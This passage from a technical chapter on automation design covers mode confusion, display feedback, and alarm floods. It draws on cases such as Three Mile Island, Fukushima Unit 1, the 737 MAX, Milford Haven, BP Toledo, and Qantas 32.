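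The simplest repair is to make the display show BLOCKED – PRESS RESET after a manual stop. An operator with the old model is still surprised, but as soon as they press STOP, while the tank has enough water. Once they learn what the label means, their model gains a third row that matches the machine's. The comparison then reaches only three pairs (Standby with Off, Running with Running, Blocked with Blocked), and none of them diverges.

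Training alone would not have done this, because an operator who starts a shift after someone else has stopped the pump may know the rule and still be unable to tell from the word OFF whether the pump is blocked. The label solves that problem only for operators who read it, and the 747-400 pilots often missed similar indications.

The other repair changes the logic so that a LOW signal starts the pump even after a manual stop. Bredereke and Lankenau count two modes as different only if the machine's future behavior may differ between them. With the new rule, as far as the operator can tell, Blocked and Standby respond the same way to every signal and button, so they are now one mode, and OFF is an accurate label for it. The RESET button no longer does anything, so the designer can remove it.

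| Machine's mode | Display | LOW | FULL | STOP pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | OFF | Running | Standby | Standby |
| Running | RUNNING | Running | Standby | Standby |

This table matches the operator's original model, so the operator doesn't have to learn or notice anything new. But the operator can no longer keep the pump off while the gauge reads LOW. If the gauge sticks at LOW, the pump will restart a second after every stop, much as the 737 MAX's trim system kept reactivating. The designer could add a separate switch, with its own label, that isolates the pump, but that creates another mode, and the designer would have to repeat the comparison with it included.

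Changing the logic is the better fix if a failure to start would do far more harm than an unnecessary start, because it does not depend on anyone reading a label in an emergency. If an unnecessary start could also be dangerous, the block should probably stay, with a display that makes the block obvious.

### Testing the predictions on pilots

A divergence found on paper may not confuse real operators. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) predicted three conflicts between a pilot and an autopilot and then tested them in a flight simulator.

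A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens mark the current state of a system. A transition between states can happen only if every place that leads into it holds a token. Pizziol and colleagues used one token for the autopilot's actual state and another for the state the pilot would believe it was in. If the autopilot changes state and the pilot does not notice, only the autopilot's token moves. A later transition that needs both tokens may then be blocked, and the analyst can detect this deadlock without listing every possible disagreement. The method assumes that the pilot knows the autopilot's rules and errs only by missing a signal.

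The researchers designed an autopilot for the study and analyzed it, finding three automatic changes that led to deadlocks. Ten light-aircraft pilots then flew a 15-minute scenario that contained all three.

In the first conflict, air traffic control told the pilot to level off below another aircraft. The speed was close to the limit, so the autopilot climbed to slow the aircraft down. In the next, a brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot just before the aircraft was due to level off, and the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm. In the last, the pilot was descending when the speed came close to the limit. The autopilot's protection required a climb, but the pilot had selected a lower altitude, so the autopilot levelled off.

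| Predicted conflict | Pilots who met it | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The autopilot climbs when told to stay level | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| The autopilot disconnects before levelling off | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| The autopilot levels off during a descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

These counts come from the results for each pilot. The paper's abstract says that eight pilots, rather than seven, failed to notice the climb.

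The pilots knew that the scenario would include abnormal situations. They had explained the autopilot's rules correctly at least twice, then practised for an hour, during which they met all three conflicts and recovered from them. Even so, only one pilot said afterwards that he had understood the level-off, and the others thought the autopilot had failed. A similar level-off confused nine of the 16 pilots in Dehais's 2015 experiment. According to Meyer and colleagues, eye-tracking in that experiment showed pilots making many short glances around the cockpit without finding the reading they needed.

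Each conflict caught out at least some pilots, which supports the predictions. But the analysis did not predict that the disconnection would be much easier to handle than the other two conflicts. Pizziol and colleagues think workload explains part of the difference. Pilots were busy entering instructions when the autopilot climbed, but they were already watching the altimeter before the disconnection. Every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of workload and practice. It also did not test whether pilots coped well with the changes the analysis had not flagged, and the researchers do not claim that their method finds every conflict.

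### The model that the analyst wrote down

All these methods can reveal only the confusions that would arise under the mental model the analyst wrote down. If the pump analyst had assumed that operators knew about the block and remembered every manual stop, the comparison would have revealed no problem with the original display.

Bredereke and Lankenau ran into this limit when they analysed a powered wheelchair that steers around obstacles. The model came from one expert user, Lankenau himself. The analysis found two problems he had not known about, including his belief that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped. They corrected the model, ran the comparison again over roughly 100,000 states, and proved that no confusion remained. They acknowledge that the proof holds only for that user's model, and only while it stays the same; a novice might have quite different beliefs about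 the chair.

Interviews do not fully solve the problem, because people can describe one rule and act on another, and their knowledge changes as they learn and forget. A model based on training material applies to more operators, but it contains what they should know, and pilots in the 737-300 experiment did not know all of it.

Rushby defends the approach by arguing that most reported automation surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. If he is right, the analyst does not need to reproduce one person's mental model exactly, since almost any reasonable model will expose the worst designs. The argument is weaker for a well-designed system with one rare exception, because the result then depends on whether the model includes that exception.

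The analyst can therefore run the comparison several times, starting with the model in the manual and then leaving out one rule at a time. For the pump, leaving out the block exposes the problem immediately. In further runs, the analyst can assume that the operator misses a signal or has forgotten the last button press. These runs catch missing knowledge better than false beliefs. For example, an analyst may not think to test the belief that RESET turns the pump on until an operator mentions it or acts on it.

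An analyst can still write down the modes around a learned component in an AI-based system, but cannot specify exactly when that component will detect something. So a model of a car's emergency braking has to allow the detector to report or miss a pedestrian at any moment. The comparison can then show whether a driver would know that braking was switched off, but not which pedestrians the car will brake for.

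## Showing what the system has done and why

A driver needs to know before a pedestrian steps out that emergency braking is off, and the operator of the invented pump needed to know that pressing STOP had blocked it. Once the automation has acted, operators need to see, besides the mode, what triggered the action, what the system commanded, what the equipment actually did, what is blocked, what comes next and how to stop it.

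Suppose the pump has started automatically, but someone has left a valve closed between it and the tank. The old display would show RUNNING. A fuller one might look like this.

| What the operator needs to know | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| What triggered the action | Tank level LOW on gauge A at 14:02:10 |
| What the system commanded | Pump ON |
| What the equipment did | Motor running, flow to tank zero |
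| What is blocked | Backup pump will not start (maintenance lockout) |
| What comes next | Pump stops when gauge A reads FULL |
| How to stop it | Press STOP; pump then stays off until RESET |

The operator can see the fault in the third row, because a running pump should produce flow, and can tell from the fourth not to wait for the backup. The first and fifth rows include the gauge's name, so an operator who distrusts gauge A knows that both the start and the stop depend on it.

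### Command and result

The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required reactor owners to fit relief and safety valves with indicators that detected either the valve's position or the flow in its discharge pipe.

To refill a tank, the controller sends a signal, the motor gets power, the valve moves, water flows and the tank level rises. A display can show any of these steps. The later ones are closer to what the operator cares about, but they respond more slowly and have more possible causes. A position switch may show an open valve while debris blocks the pipe. A flow meter gives better evidence that water is moving, but a meter upstream of a break also measures water that never reaches the tank. The tank level matters most, but a large enough leak can make it fall even when the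 pump works perfectly.

It makes sense to show the system's command beside, but visibly separate from, at least one measurement of its effect. If the two disagree, the operator knows roughly where to look for the fault. A single word such as OPEN hides any disagreement, because the operator can't tell whether it refers to the command or the measurement.

The designer also has to allow for the time a valve takes to move. If a valve takes 20 seconds to open, the display should read OPENING for those 20 seconds, then FAILED TO OPEN if the valve is still not open. Changing the message sooner would produce false reports of failure, and changing it later would use up time the crew may need.

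### When the sensor has failed

When a sensor fails, the worst thing a display can do is show the commanded value or the last good reading instead of the missing measurement, because both look like current readings. A blank is safer, but operators may take it to mean zero or "nothing wrong". On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped when the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, just as it would have if the stall had ended.

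When a sensor fails, the display should mark its reading as invalid, give the time of the last good reading, and state whether the automation is still using that sensor. It should also direct operators to another measurement that the fault doesn't affect. When two sensors disagree, the equipment usually can't tell which one is wrong, but it can still usefully report the disagreement. The 737 MAX was supposed to have an alert for disagreement between its angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional angle gauge. The Lion Air aircraft didn't have the gauge, so its pilots saw several effects of the bad sensor but no message about the sensor itself.

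Some failed sensors keep giving plausible values, and no display can mark a fault that the equipment has not detected. This is the best reason to show related measurements together. An operator who sees a high tank level beside a pump that has delivered no water can at least notice that something is odd.

### Norman's argument

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990) that poor feedback causes most of the trouble people blame on automation. He imagined one captain handing control to the autopilot and another handing it to the first officer. From each captain's point of view, the flying is now automated. But if the aircraft started pulling to one side, the first officer would probably mention having to correct for it more and more, while the autopilot would keep correcting without alerting the crew until it reached its limit.

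In February 1985, an engine on the right wing of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left, while the crew concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered. Norman compared this with a report from another airliner, whose captain saw that the control wheel was turned to one side while the autopilot flew. He had the autopilot disconnected and felt the aircraft roll, which confirmed that it was losing fuel from one wing.

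Both autopilots masked an imbalance that was visible in the position of the control wheel, but only one captain happened to look. Norman concluded that automation of that period was in an awkward middle range, capable enough to take over from people but not to keep them informed, and that designers could improve it by making it either simpler or more intelligent.

His cases and thought experiment could not show how much of the trouble comes from poor feedback. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined suggest that the degree of automation matters too, but the two are hard to separate because systems that do more also tend to leave more of their work out of sight. His argument is most useful as design advice. If people are too slow to replace the automation in an emergency system, its designer can still change what it shows. But putting the information in the cockpit was not enough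 on the 747, where the wheel was in plain view.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

The most serious case occurred at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, where a display went dark. The unit had two isolation condensers to remove heat after a shutdown. Steam from the reactor passed through pipes in a tank of cool water, turned back into water and ran down into the reactor by gravity, so the system needed open valves but no pumps. The following account relies mainly on the 2011 and 2012 reports of the government's Investigation Committee, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura.

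An earthquake shut the reactor down at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Six minutes later, rising pressure started both condensers automatically. They cooled the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, so the operators stopped them at about 15:03. The operators then controlled the pressure with one condenser by opening and closing a single valve, which they last closed at about 15:34. Within minutes, the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment. The earthquake had already cut off the mains supply, and the flooding now disabled Unit 1's emergency generators and batteries, so the lights and gauges on the control panel went out.

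The condensers also had a circuit that detected broken pipes and closed the valves to keep radioactive steam from escaping. Its designers had made it fail safe, so when it lost control power it signalled the valves to close, as if a pipe had broken. Closing them would have contained a leak, but it was dangerous for a reactor with no other cooling. How far each valve moved depended on whether it still had power when the signal came, and investigators could not determine the final position of the valves inside the containment.

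The operators no longer had any indication of whether the valves were open. According to the Committee, none of them had seen the condensers operate before that day. They had heard from older colleagues that a working condenser blew steam noisily out of two vents in the reactor building's wall.

At 18:18 some battery power returned, and green lights showed that two of the valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. They worried that the tank had run out of water, and at 18:25 they closed one of the valves again. An inspection that October found the tank about 65 per cent full.

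Staff in the site's emergency centre, in another building, did not register that the valve was closed. They and staff at the company's headquarters in Tokyo still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor. At about 21:19 a water-level gauge began giving readings again and showed water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, which fitted that belief. The gauge was wrong, and later analyses put the start of core damage earlier in the evening. The plant's director, Masao Yoshida, began to doubt the condenser only shortly before midnight, after a reading of very high pressure in the containment.

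A better panel would also have lost power, so part of the remedy lies outside the display. Operators could have had a printed notice, at the panel and in the emergency centre, that the condenser valves close when control power fails. The position lights could have had their own small battery. The emergency centre could have logged each status with its source and time, recording "valve last known closed, 15:34" instead of "condenser running".

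It is less certain that this would have saved the core, because reopening the outer valves early might have achieved little if the inner ones were nearly shut. But the people deciding which of several reactors to help first would no longer have believed that Unit 1 could wait.

### The 737 MAX's load reduction device

An automatic action can also work as intended but have a side effect that nobody has explained to the crew. The 737 MAX's CFM LEAP-1B engines contain a load reduction device. If a bird breaks a fan blade, the unbalanced fan shakes the engine and the wing. The device then gives way mechanically and disconnects the fan, which spins down without shaking everything else. Pilots cannot trigger or stop the device.

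EASA's *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025) explains that, as a side effect, oil can leak into the engine's compressor when the device gives way. Airliners take their cabin air from the compressor, so the hot oil becomes smoke in the air supply. The flight deck gets its air mainly from the left engine, and the cabin from both.

The device activated twice in 2023, both times on Southwest Airlines aircraft that had hit birds after take-off. On 5 March, near Havana, smoke filled the cabin. On 20 December, flight 554 was climbing out of New Orleans when a bird hit the left engine. The aircraft shook violently, and the captain called for the checklist for an engine fire or severe damage. The first officer had just started it when white smoke poured into the cockpit. The crew told investigators that the smoke filled it within about 5 seconds, according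 to the NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026). The first officer could not see the captain clearly, and the captain could hardly see his instruments. They put on masks and carried on. The first officer pulled the engine fire switch, which closes the valve that lets air from that engine into the aircraft, and the smoke then cleared quickly. They landed with all 139 people on board unhurt.

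Pilots had not been told about the device, which appeared in the mechanics' manual but not in theirs, according to a 2024 Seattle Times article carried by AviationPros as *After 2 Serious 737 Max Engine Incidents at Southwest, Boeing Alerts Pilots*. Boeing's reasons were that the device does not affect handling, crews cannot influence it, and no procedure changes when it activates. Boeing's safety review board had also looked at the Havana flight and decided that it was not a safety concern.

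Boeing was right about the device but should have gone further, because the smoke makes the choice of checklist matter. The ordinary engine-failure checklist stops the engine but leaves the air flowing. RecallCheck's *BOEING 737-8*, a copy of the NTSB's record of the incident, includes the smoke checklist in force at the time. Its early steps dealt mainly with electrical equipment. The crew was to turn off the right-hand air-conditioning unit only at step twenty and, if the smoke was not getting worse, to wait two minutes before trying the left. That order is wrong for smoke from the left engine. The severe-damage checklist, which the captain had chosen, reached the fire switch at step four.

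One sign that called for that checklist was vibration together with abnormal engine readings. The device is designed to reduce vibration, so a crew might feel the shaking fade and choose the milder checklist. This risk is unproven. The FAA told The Seattle Times it had no evidence that engine symptoms misled either Southwest crew. The New Orleans captain chose his checklist before he saw any smoke, and his crew managed without knowing that the device existed.

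They may not have known what cleared the smoke, either. According to the NTSB's record, about 15 seconds after the bird strike the engine's core had slowed enough that the air valve would have closed by itself. If the first officer pulled the switch later than that, which seems likely given the time needed for the masks and the checklist, the valve had already closed automatically and his mistake would have been harmless. In another case, the core might keep turning fast enough to hold the valve open, and EASA warns that the smoke would then continue until the crew shut down the engine or cut off its air. A line reading LEFT ENGINE AIR – SHUT, based on the valve's measured position, would show a crew which situation they were in.

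On 9 February 2024, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin directing them to the severe-damage checklist whenever an engine failure came with smoke. Southwest briefed its pilots five days later, and the permanent manual changes followed that November.

In June 2025 the NTSB recommended further action in *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*. It made one urgent recommendation, that the FAA make sure airlines informed their crews. It also asked Boeing and CFM to finish a software change that would limit the smoke, and asked American and European regulators to make the change compulsory. It wanted regulators to check related engines on Airbus and Chinese aircraft too. The FAA had decided in November 2024 that the problem did not need immediate action.

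In May 2026 the NTSB recommended that the FAA and the industry develop standard, realistic simulations of smoke in the cockpit for pilot training. It also recommended that the FAA add them to its guidance for inspectors and that two airline associations pass on what happened at New Orleans. Until then, instructors who chose to include smoke just announced that the cockpit was filling with it. The captain of flight 554, who also evaluated other pilots, said that discussing stress and surprise in a briefing room had not prepared him.

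The software fix would detect that the device has activated and close the air valve automatically, but no approval seems to have been announced by early October 2026. The makers first expected to finish it in early 2026. In April the US Department of Transportation's inspector general expected completion within the year and installation across the fleet by mid-2028, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*. The companies gave the Associated Press (2026) no immediate update in May. Broderick, in *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix*, said that the fix was on track for 2026 and that the FAA planned to mandate it.

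As with the invented pump, changing the logic is better than adding a label, especially when smoke may hide the label. The inspector general knew of no further activations as of January 2026, so the case for hurrying is weaker than the two flights alone would suggest. But he counted 612 of these aircraft at US airlines alone, and until those aircraft have the software, their crews depend on choosing the right checklist.

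### When more information helps

Researchers call a system transparent if people can see what it is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has. Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021), in which licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator with displays that showed more or less of the automation's activity. Making ordinary plant automation more visible generally helped. The benefit did not reliably extend to agent-oriented automation, which takes on larger tasks and interacts with the crew more like a colleague. Skraaning and Jamieson caution designers against assuming that it will.

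This fits poorly with Norman's model of good feedback, which was a talkative colleague. Operators can read a valve symbol that changes shape at a glance, but a running commentary takes sustained attention and arrives whether or not the crew is free to listen. Nuclear crews also have several people to share the reading, so a lone driver or pilot might gain less than they did.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that people choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles made better decisions, and took no longer, when an AI planner showed more of its reasoning. But the study did not test people trying to stop a machine that was already moving.

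Adults read ordinary text at about four words a second, so a 20-word explanation takes about 5 seconds to read. In the earlier worked example, 10 per cent of crews never find the answer. If the explanation halved that share to 5 per cent, reading it would still delay every crew by 5 seconds.

| Time limit | Crews who fail without the text | Crews who fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 16% | 19% |
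| 60 seconds | 10% | 5% |

When crews have 20 seconds to respond, the text does more harm than good, because it makes more slow crews miss the deadline than it prevents from making a mistake. When they have a minute, it halves the number of failures. These numbers are invented, but the same text can clearly be right for a reactor and wrong for a cockpit near the ground.

A designer can avoid much of this burden by not showing everything at once. The display should show what the equipment did and how to stop it in a few large words, always in the same place. The crew of flight 554 struggled to see their switches and checklist through the smoke, and could not have used a paragraph about the engine. The trigger and the next step can go below these words, with sensor histories and the full logic on a separate page for when the operator has time. Any mismatch between what the system commanded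 and what happened should move to the top automatically, because an operator who doesn't suspect one has no reason to look for it.

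## Designing alarms for a major fault

When little else is happening, operators can easily spot a mismatch that moves to the top of a display. In a major fault, it may appear along with a hundred alarms, as the evidence of the open valve did at Three Mile Island, and the crew has to find it among them.

### How one fault becomes many alarms

An alarm system usually monitors each reading separately and raises an alarm when that reading crosses a limit, so a major fault can set off many accurate alarms, nearly all of them about the same event. If an electrical supply board fails, for example, it raises a loss-of-voltage alarm. Every pump it fed stops and raises another, the pipes behind the pumps lose flow and pressure, and instruments that drew power from the board report faults. Then the emergency system closes valves and stops the feed, which pushes more readings past limits chosen for normal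 running.

Aircraft have the same problem. The NTSB explained in its 2019 report that in closely connected systems, one part's failure registers in every system linked to it. The Lion Air crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, although one bad sensor had caused all three problems.

The order in which alarms arrive is a poor guide to the cause. A pressure switch may respond almost instantly, while the control system checks the supply board's voltage only every few seconds, so the pressure alarm can appear on the list before the alarm for the voltage fault that caused it.

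Engineers call a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them an alarm flood.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

On a Sunday morning, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire in one of them. The operators spent the next few hours trying to steady the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. At 1:23 p.m., about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, but the harm could have been much worse on a weekday, when more people would have been on site.

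The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traced the release to a valve at the outlet of a distillation column. The valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the column until liquid overflowed through the relief valves into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The drum that catches liquid in that system also filled. Liquid then surged into a corroded pipe designed for gas, and the pipe broke.

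To find the fault, the operators had to work out that liquid was entering the column but not leaving it. No screen gave an overview of the process, so they would have had to compare flows and levels from several screens. They would also have had to doubt the control system's indication that a valve was open.

HSE's investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even with two operators sharing the work, each had less than five seconds per alarm, which was enough time to silence it but hardly enough to investigate it.

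HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes the accident partly to the alarm flood, but also to poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to think, but the closed valve would still have looked open to them.

### Deciding which alarms to have

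Three documents now guide most alarm design in the process industries: the International Society of Automation's standard, ISA-18.2; its international version, IEC 62682; and publication 191, a guide from a users' association called EEMUA. The ISA published its standard in 2009, and the international version followed in 2014. According to the ISA, its committee's leaders also led work on the international version, and the committee based the next edition of ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), on that text. The IEC published the second edition of IEC 62682 in 2022. The three documents differ in detail but describe much the same design process.

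1. Admit an alarm only if the operator has to do something about it, and soon. A message that a pump has started as planned belongs in a log. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the guide's fourth edition, has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, so that useful information doesn't have to become an alarm.
2. Write down each alarm's likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long they have. If two alarms have identical entries, the plant probably needs only one.
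3. Set the priority from the severity of the consequence and the time left to prevent it. A common target is about 5 per cent high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. At Milford Haven most alarms had high priority, so the label gave the operators no help in choosing among them.
4. Suppress alarms that the state of the plant makes meaningless, such as low flow behind a pump that someone has deliberately switched off.
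5. Measure how many alarms each operator receives, and repair or remove the alarms that sound most often.

The time in step 2 has to pass a basic test: the time available must be at least the time required. BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, failed this test on 20 September 2022. The refinery relied on operators responding to high-level alarms to keep a tower from overflowing with naphtha, a light, flammable petroleum liquid. According to the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP's own guidance accepted this kind of protection only if operators would have enough time to respond. After an operator opened a valve to relieve another vessel, the tower filled in about 14 minutes. About seven minutes later, the overflow had filled the part of the next drum that its level instruments could measure. Nothing was in place to stop the flow automatically.

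One of the drum's level instruments was also misleading. It was calibrated for a watery liquid, and because naphtha is lighter, it read only about 67 per cent even when the measured part of the drum was full, which was too low to trigger its highest alarm. Two employees, who may have thought the drum held the watery liquid, drained the drum onto the ground. The vapour ignited and killed them both.

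While that alarm stayed silent, thousands of others sounded. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* counts 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire and attributes delays and mistakes in dealing with the overflow to the excess. AIHA (2024), an association of occupational health specialists, reports a peak of 281 alarms in ten minutes. That is a slightly higher rate than at Milford Haven 28 years earlier.

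### When is it a flood?

ISA-18.2 counts a flood as starting when an operator receives more than 10 new alarms in 10 minutes and ending when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes. AIHA reports that the CSB used the same limit of 10 at Toledo. The limit is a rule of thumb, since an operator may easily handle ten alarms with obvious responses but not two that seem to call for opposite actions.

| Measure, for each operator | Usual target |
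|---|---|
| Average rate over a month | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes, and no more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 |
| Share of time spent in a flood | Less than 1 per cent |

A plant's alarm system can meet the monthly targets and still be unusable in an emergency. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods. If all 3,712 of Toledo's alarms had gone to one operator, and the rest of the month had been silent, the average would have been 0.86 alarms per ten minutes, within the target. Twelve hours is 1.7 per cent of the month, so Toledo would have exceeded the limit on time in flood. Milford Haven's last 10.7 minutes would not have exceeded that limit, because they are only 0.02 per cent of a month.

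The CSB therefore wants plants to judge each flood separately. It asked the ISA to add targets for the number of floods and for each flood's duration, number of alarms and peak alarm rate. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the ISA agreed and supplied a timetable, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025.

Earlier editions of EEMUA's guide already gave figures for the aftermath of an upset. Fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 are likely to make operators abandon the alarm system. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for the plant, the CSB told the refinery to adopt this guidance and stop relying on a single monthly average. The summary reports that the refinery's new owner did so and now tracks and reviews every case in which an operator's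 console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

### From sixty alarms to three

Suppose that supply board B, which feeds eight pumps in a chemical plant, loses power. Within two minutes, the operator receives 60 alarms. An operator who can deal with 10 alarms every 10 minutes would need an hour to get through them.

| Alarms | Number | What the new rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Board B has no voltage | 1 | Show it |
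| Pump stopped | 8 | Hide them while board B is dead |
| Low flow or low pressure behind those pumps | 16 | Hide them while board B is dead |
| Instrument or heater without power | 21 | Hide them while board B is dead |
| Valve or feed moved by the emergency shutdown | 12 | Hide each one that reached its commanded position |
| Backup cooling pump has not started | 1 | Show it |
| Reactor temperature high | 1 | Show it |

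The operator now sees that the power has gone, the backup pump has not started and the reactor is getting hot, so the next job is obvious. If one of the 12 shutdown valves had stuck, its alarm would also have appeared, because the rule compares each valve's measured position with its commanded position.

Suppose that four minutes after the power failure the pipe behind pump 3 breaks, and flammable liquid begins to leak out. The pressure there has been low since the pump stopped, so the break causes no new alarm, and the rule is hiding the earlier low-pressure alarm. The operator sees the same three alarms as before. When the power comes back, pump 3 restarts and pushes more liquid out of the break.

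Repeating the low-pressure alarm would not help much, since the operator would reasonably attribute it to the power failure. The designer needs a reading that the power failure alone would not explain. The level in the tank that supplies pump 3 would work, as would a gas detector near the pipe, provided that neither sensor gets its power from board B.

In some pipes, a one-way valve keeps the pressure up after a power failure stops the pump. If the pipe broke four minutes later, it would set off a new low-pressure alarm, and a rule that hides such alarms for as long as the power is out would hide this one too. A better rule would hide only the alarms that arrive in the first minute, when the power failure explains them.

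The rule can also take effect when it shouldn't. If the voltage sensor on board B fails while the board is still live, the system will hide the alarm for any pump that stops for another reason. Requiring two separate signs of lost power, such as zero voltage and all eight pumps stopped, makes that mistake less likely.

For each alarm that a rule would hide, the designer has to ask which other faults could cause it and how the operator would learn of them. If the operator would have no other good way to learn of a fault that could kill someone, the alarm should stay in view, even if this makes the list longer. A separate list of hidden alarms helps with later diagnosis, but a busy operator is unlikely to open it in the first few minutes.

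### Does it help operators?

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested alarm filtering in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One group saw every alarm, while another saw only the more critical ones. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling failure set off an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

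During the alarm flood, participants with filtering were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, and they kept the temperature under control for longer. In the other two scenarios, which had no flood, the groups made errors at about the same rate. This would be expected if filtering helps mainly when there are many alarms.

The evidence is fairly weak, though. A difference in errors at least this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if filtering had no effect (p = 0.034), and this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups. The group without filtering also did better on a measure of how closely participants followed the settings in the procedure. The experiment didn't test a second fault hidden by the filter, so it doesn't show how often the benefit would outweigh that risk.

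### Ordering messages in an aircraft

Most modern airliners send their alerts through a central computer. Airbus's version is the electronic centralised aircraft monitor, or ECAM. It ranks the alerts by urgency and displays the steps for each one, so the pilots don't have to find the checklist in a book. During take-off and landing it holds back less important alerts, much as a chemical plant's alarm system hides alarms that don't matter in the plant's current state.

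A ranked list may still leave the crew to find the cause, as ECAM did on flight 447. The French investigators recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for such cases. According to the NTSB, that recommendation was closed in February 2019 with a response rated "partially adequate".

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Pieces went through the left wing and cut fuel lines, hydraulic lines and a lot of wiring. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the initial ECAM messages and their procedures. They landed back at Singapore nearly two hours after take-off, and nobody was hurt.

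ECAM did much of what its designers intended. Dozens of systems had reported faults, and the crew could deal with them in a sensible order, with the steps for each on the screen. The cockpit also held five pilots instead of the usual two or three, because one captain was assessing the flight's captain and another was supervising the assessment. One pilot could fly while others read, checked and argued about the messages.

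But the computer treated the damage as many separate failures. It had no message for an engine that had burst and sent metal through the wing, and it depended on whatever sensors and wires had survived. Some of the steps it displayed were risky in a damaged aircraft. When it displayed a step for correcting a fuel imbalance, the crew decided not to move fuel because they could not be sure that the fuel system was intact. One pilot went back to the cabin, looked at the wing through a window, and saw damage that no message had described.

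The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that he stopped trying to track what had failed and instead asked himself which systems still worked. This was a good way to simplify the problem, and he would not have arrived at it from a list of failures.

The crew could take fifty minutes because their aircraft could still fly and had plenty of fuel, whereas the crew of flight 447 had less than five. A crew with so little time needs to know the few actions that will keep the aircraft flying before it needs a complete list of failures.

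### What the NTSB asked for

After the 737 MAX accidents, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA two recommendations about this problem. Recommendation A-19-15 was to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make direct and indirect failure indications clearer and put them in a better order, so that pilots respond sooner and more effectively. A-19-16 was to require such tools on large aircraft once the standards existed.

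As the NTSB points out, an FAA team had already reported in 1996 that secondary warnings on some aircraft made it hard for crews to identify the primary failure, and had called for better diagnostic tools. US rules already required that pilots be able to understand alerts when several appear together.

A tool that names the primary failure carries the same risk as the rule for board B. If it is wrong, or there are two primary failures, it will draw the crew's attention away from the evidence. A safer display puts the most urgent action first, gives the suspected cause separately and keeps visible any reading that the cause doesn't explain. On Qantas 32, a message reading "engine 2 failed" would have been true, but the crew also needed to know about the damage to the wing.

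### The dispute over the newest 737s

The 737 has no central system like ECAM. A caution light directs pilots to a group of systems, and they choose the checklist themselves. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 barred the FAA from certifying a large airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system separated warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Two versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still awaiting approval as that date approached.

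Boeing asked for an exemption, arguing that pilots who move between versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits work alike, and that a new alerting system on only two versions could cause mistakes. The Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, opposed the exemption, as did relatives of people killed in the two crashes. The union said a modern system would reduce startle and confusion when several things failed at once.

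Boeing's argument has some force, because a pilot who expects one cockpit and meets another is clearly at risk of mode confusion. But the argument would apply equally to every future 737, so accepting it means keeping the oldest alerting design in Boeing's range for as long as the aircraft is in production. Airlines could also have trained pilots to handle a mixed fleet, at a cost.

In December 2022 Congress granted the exemption on two conditions. Boeing has to add a third source of angle-of-attack data, which a computer calculates from other measurements, and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning or overspeed alert. Within three years of the MAX 10's certification, airlines will have to fit both to the MAX aircraft they already fly. These changes should prevent or quieten much of what the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced. They would help less with a different fault, because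 the crew would still have to work out which of several alerts to deal with first.

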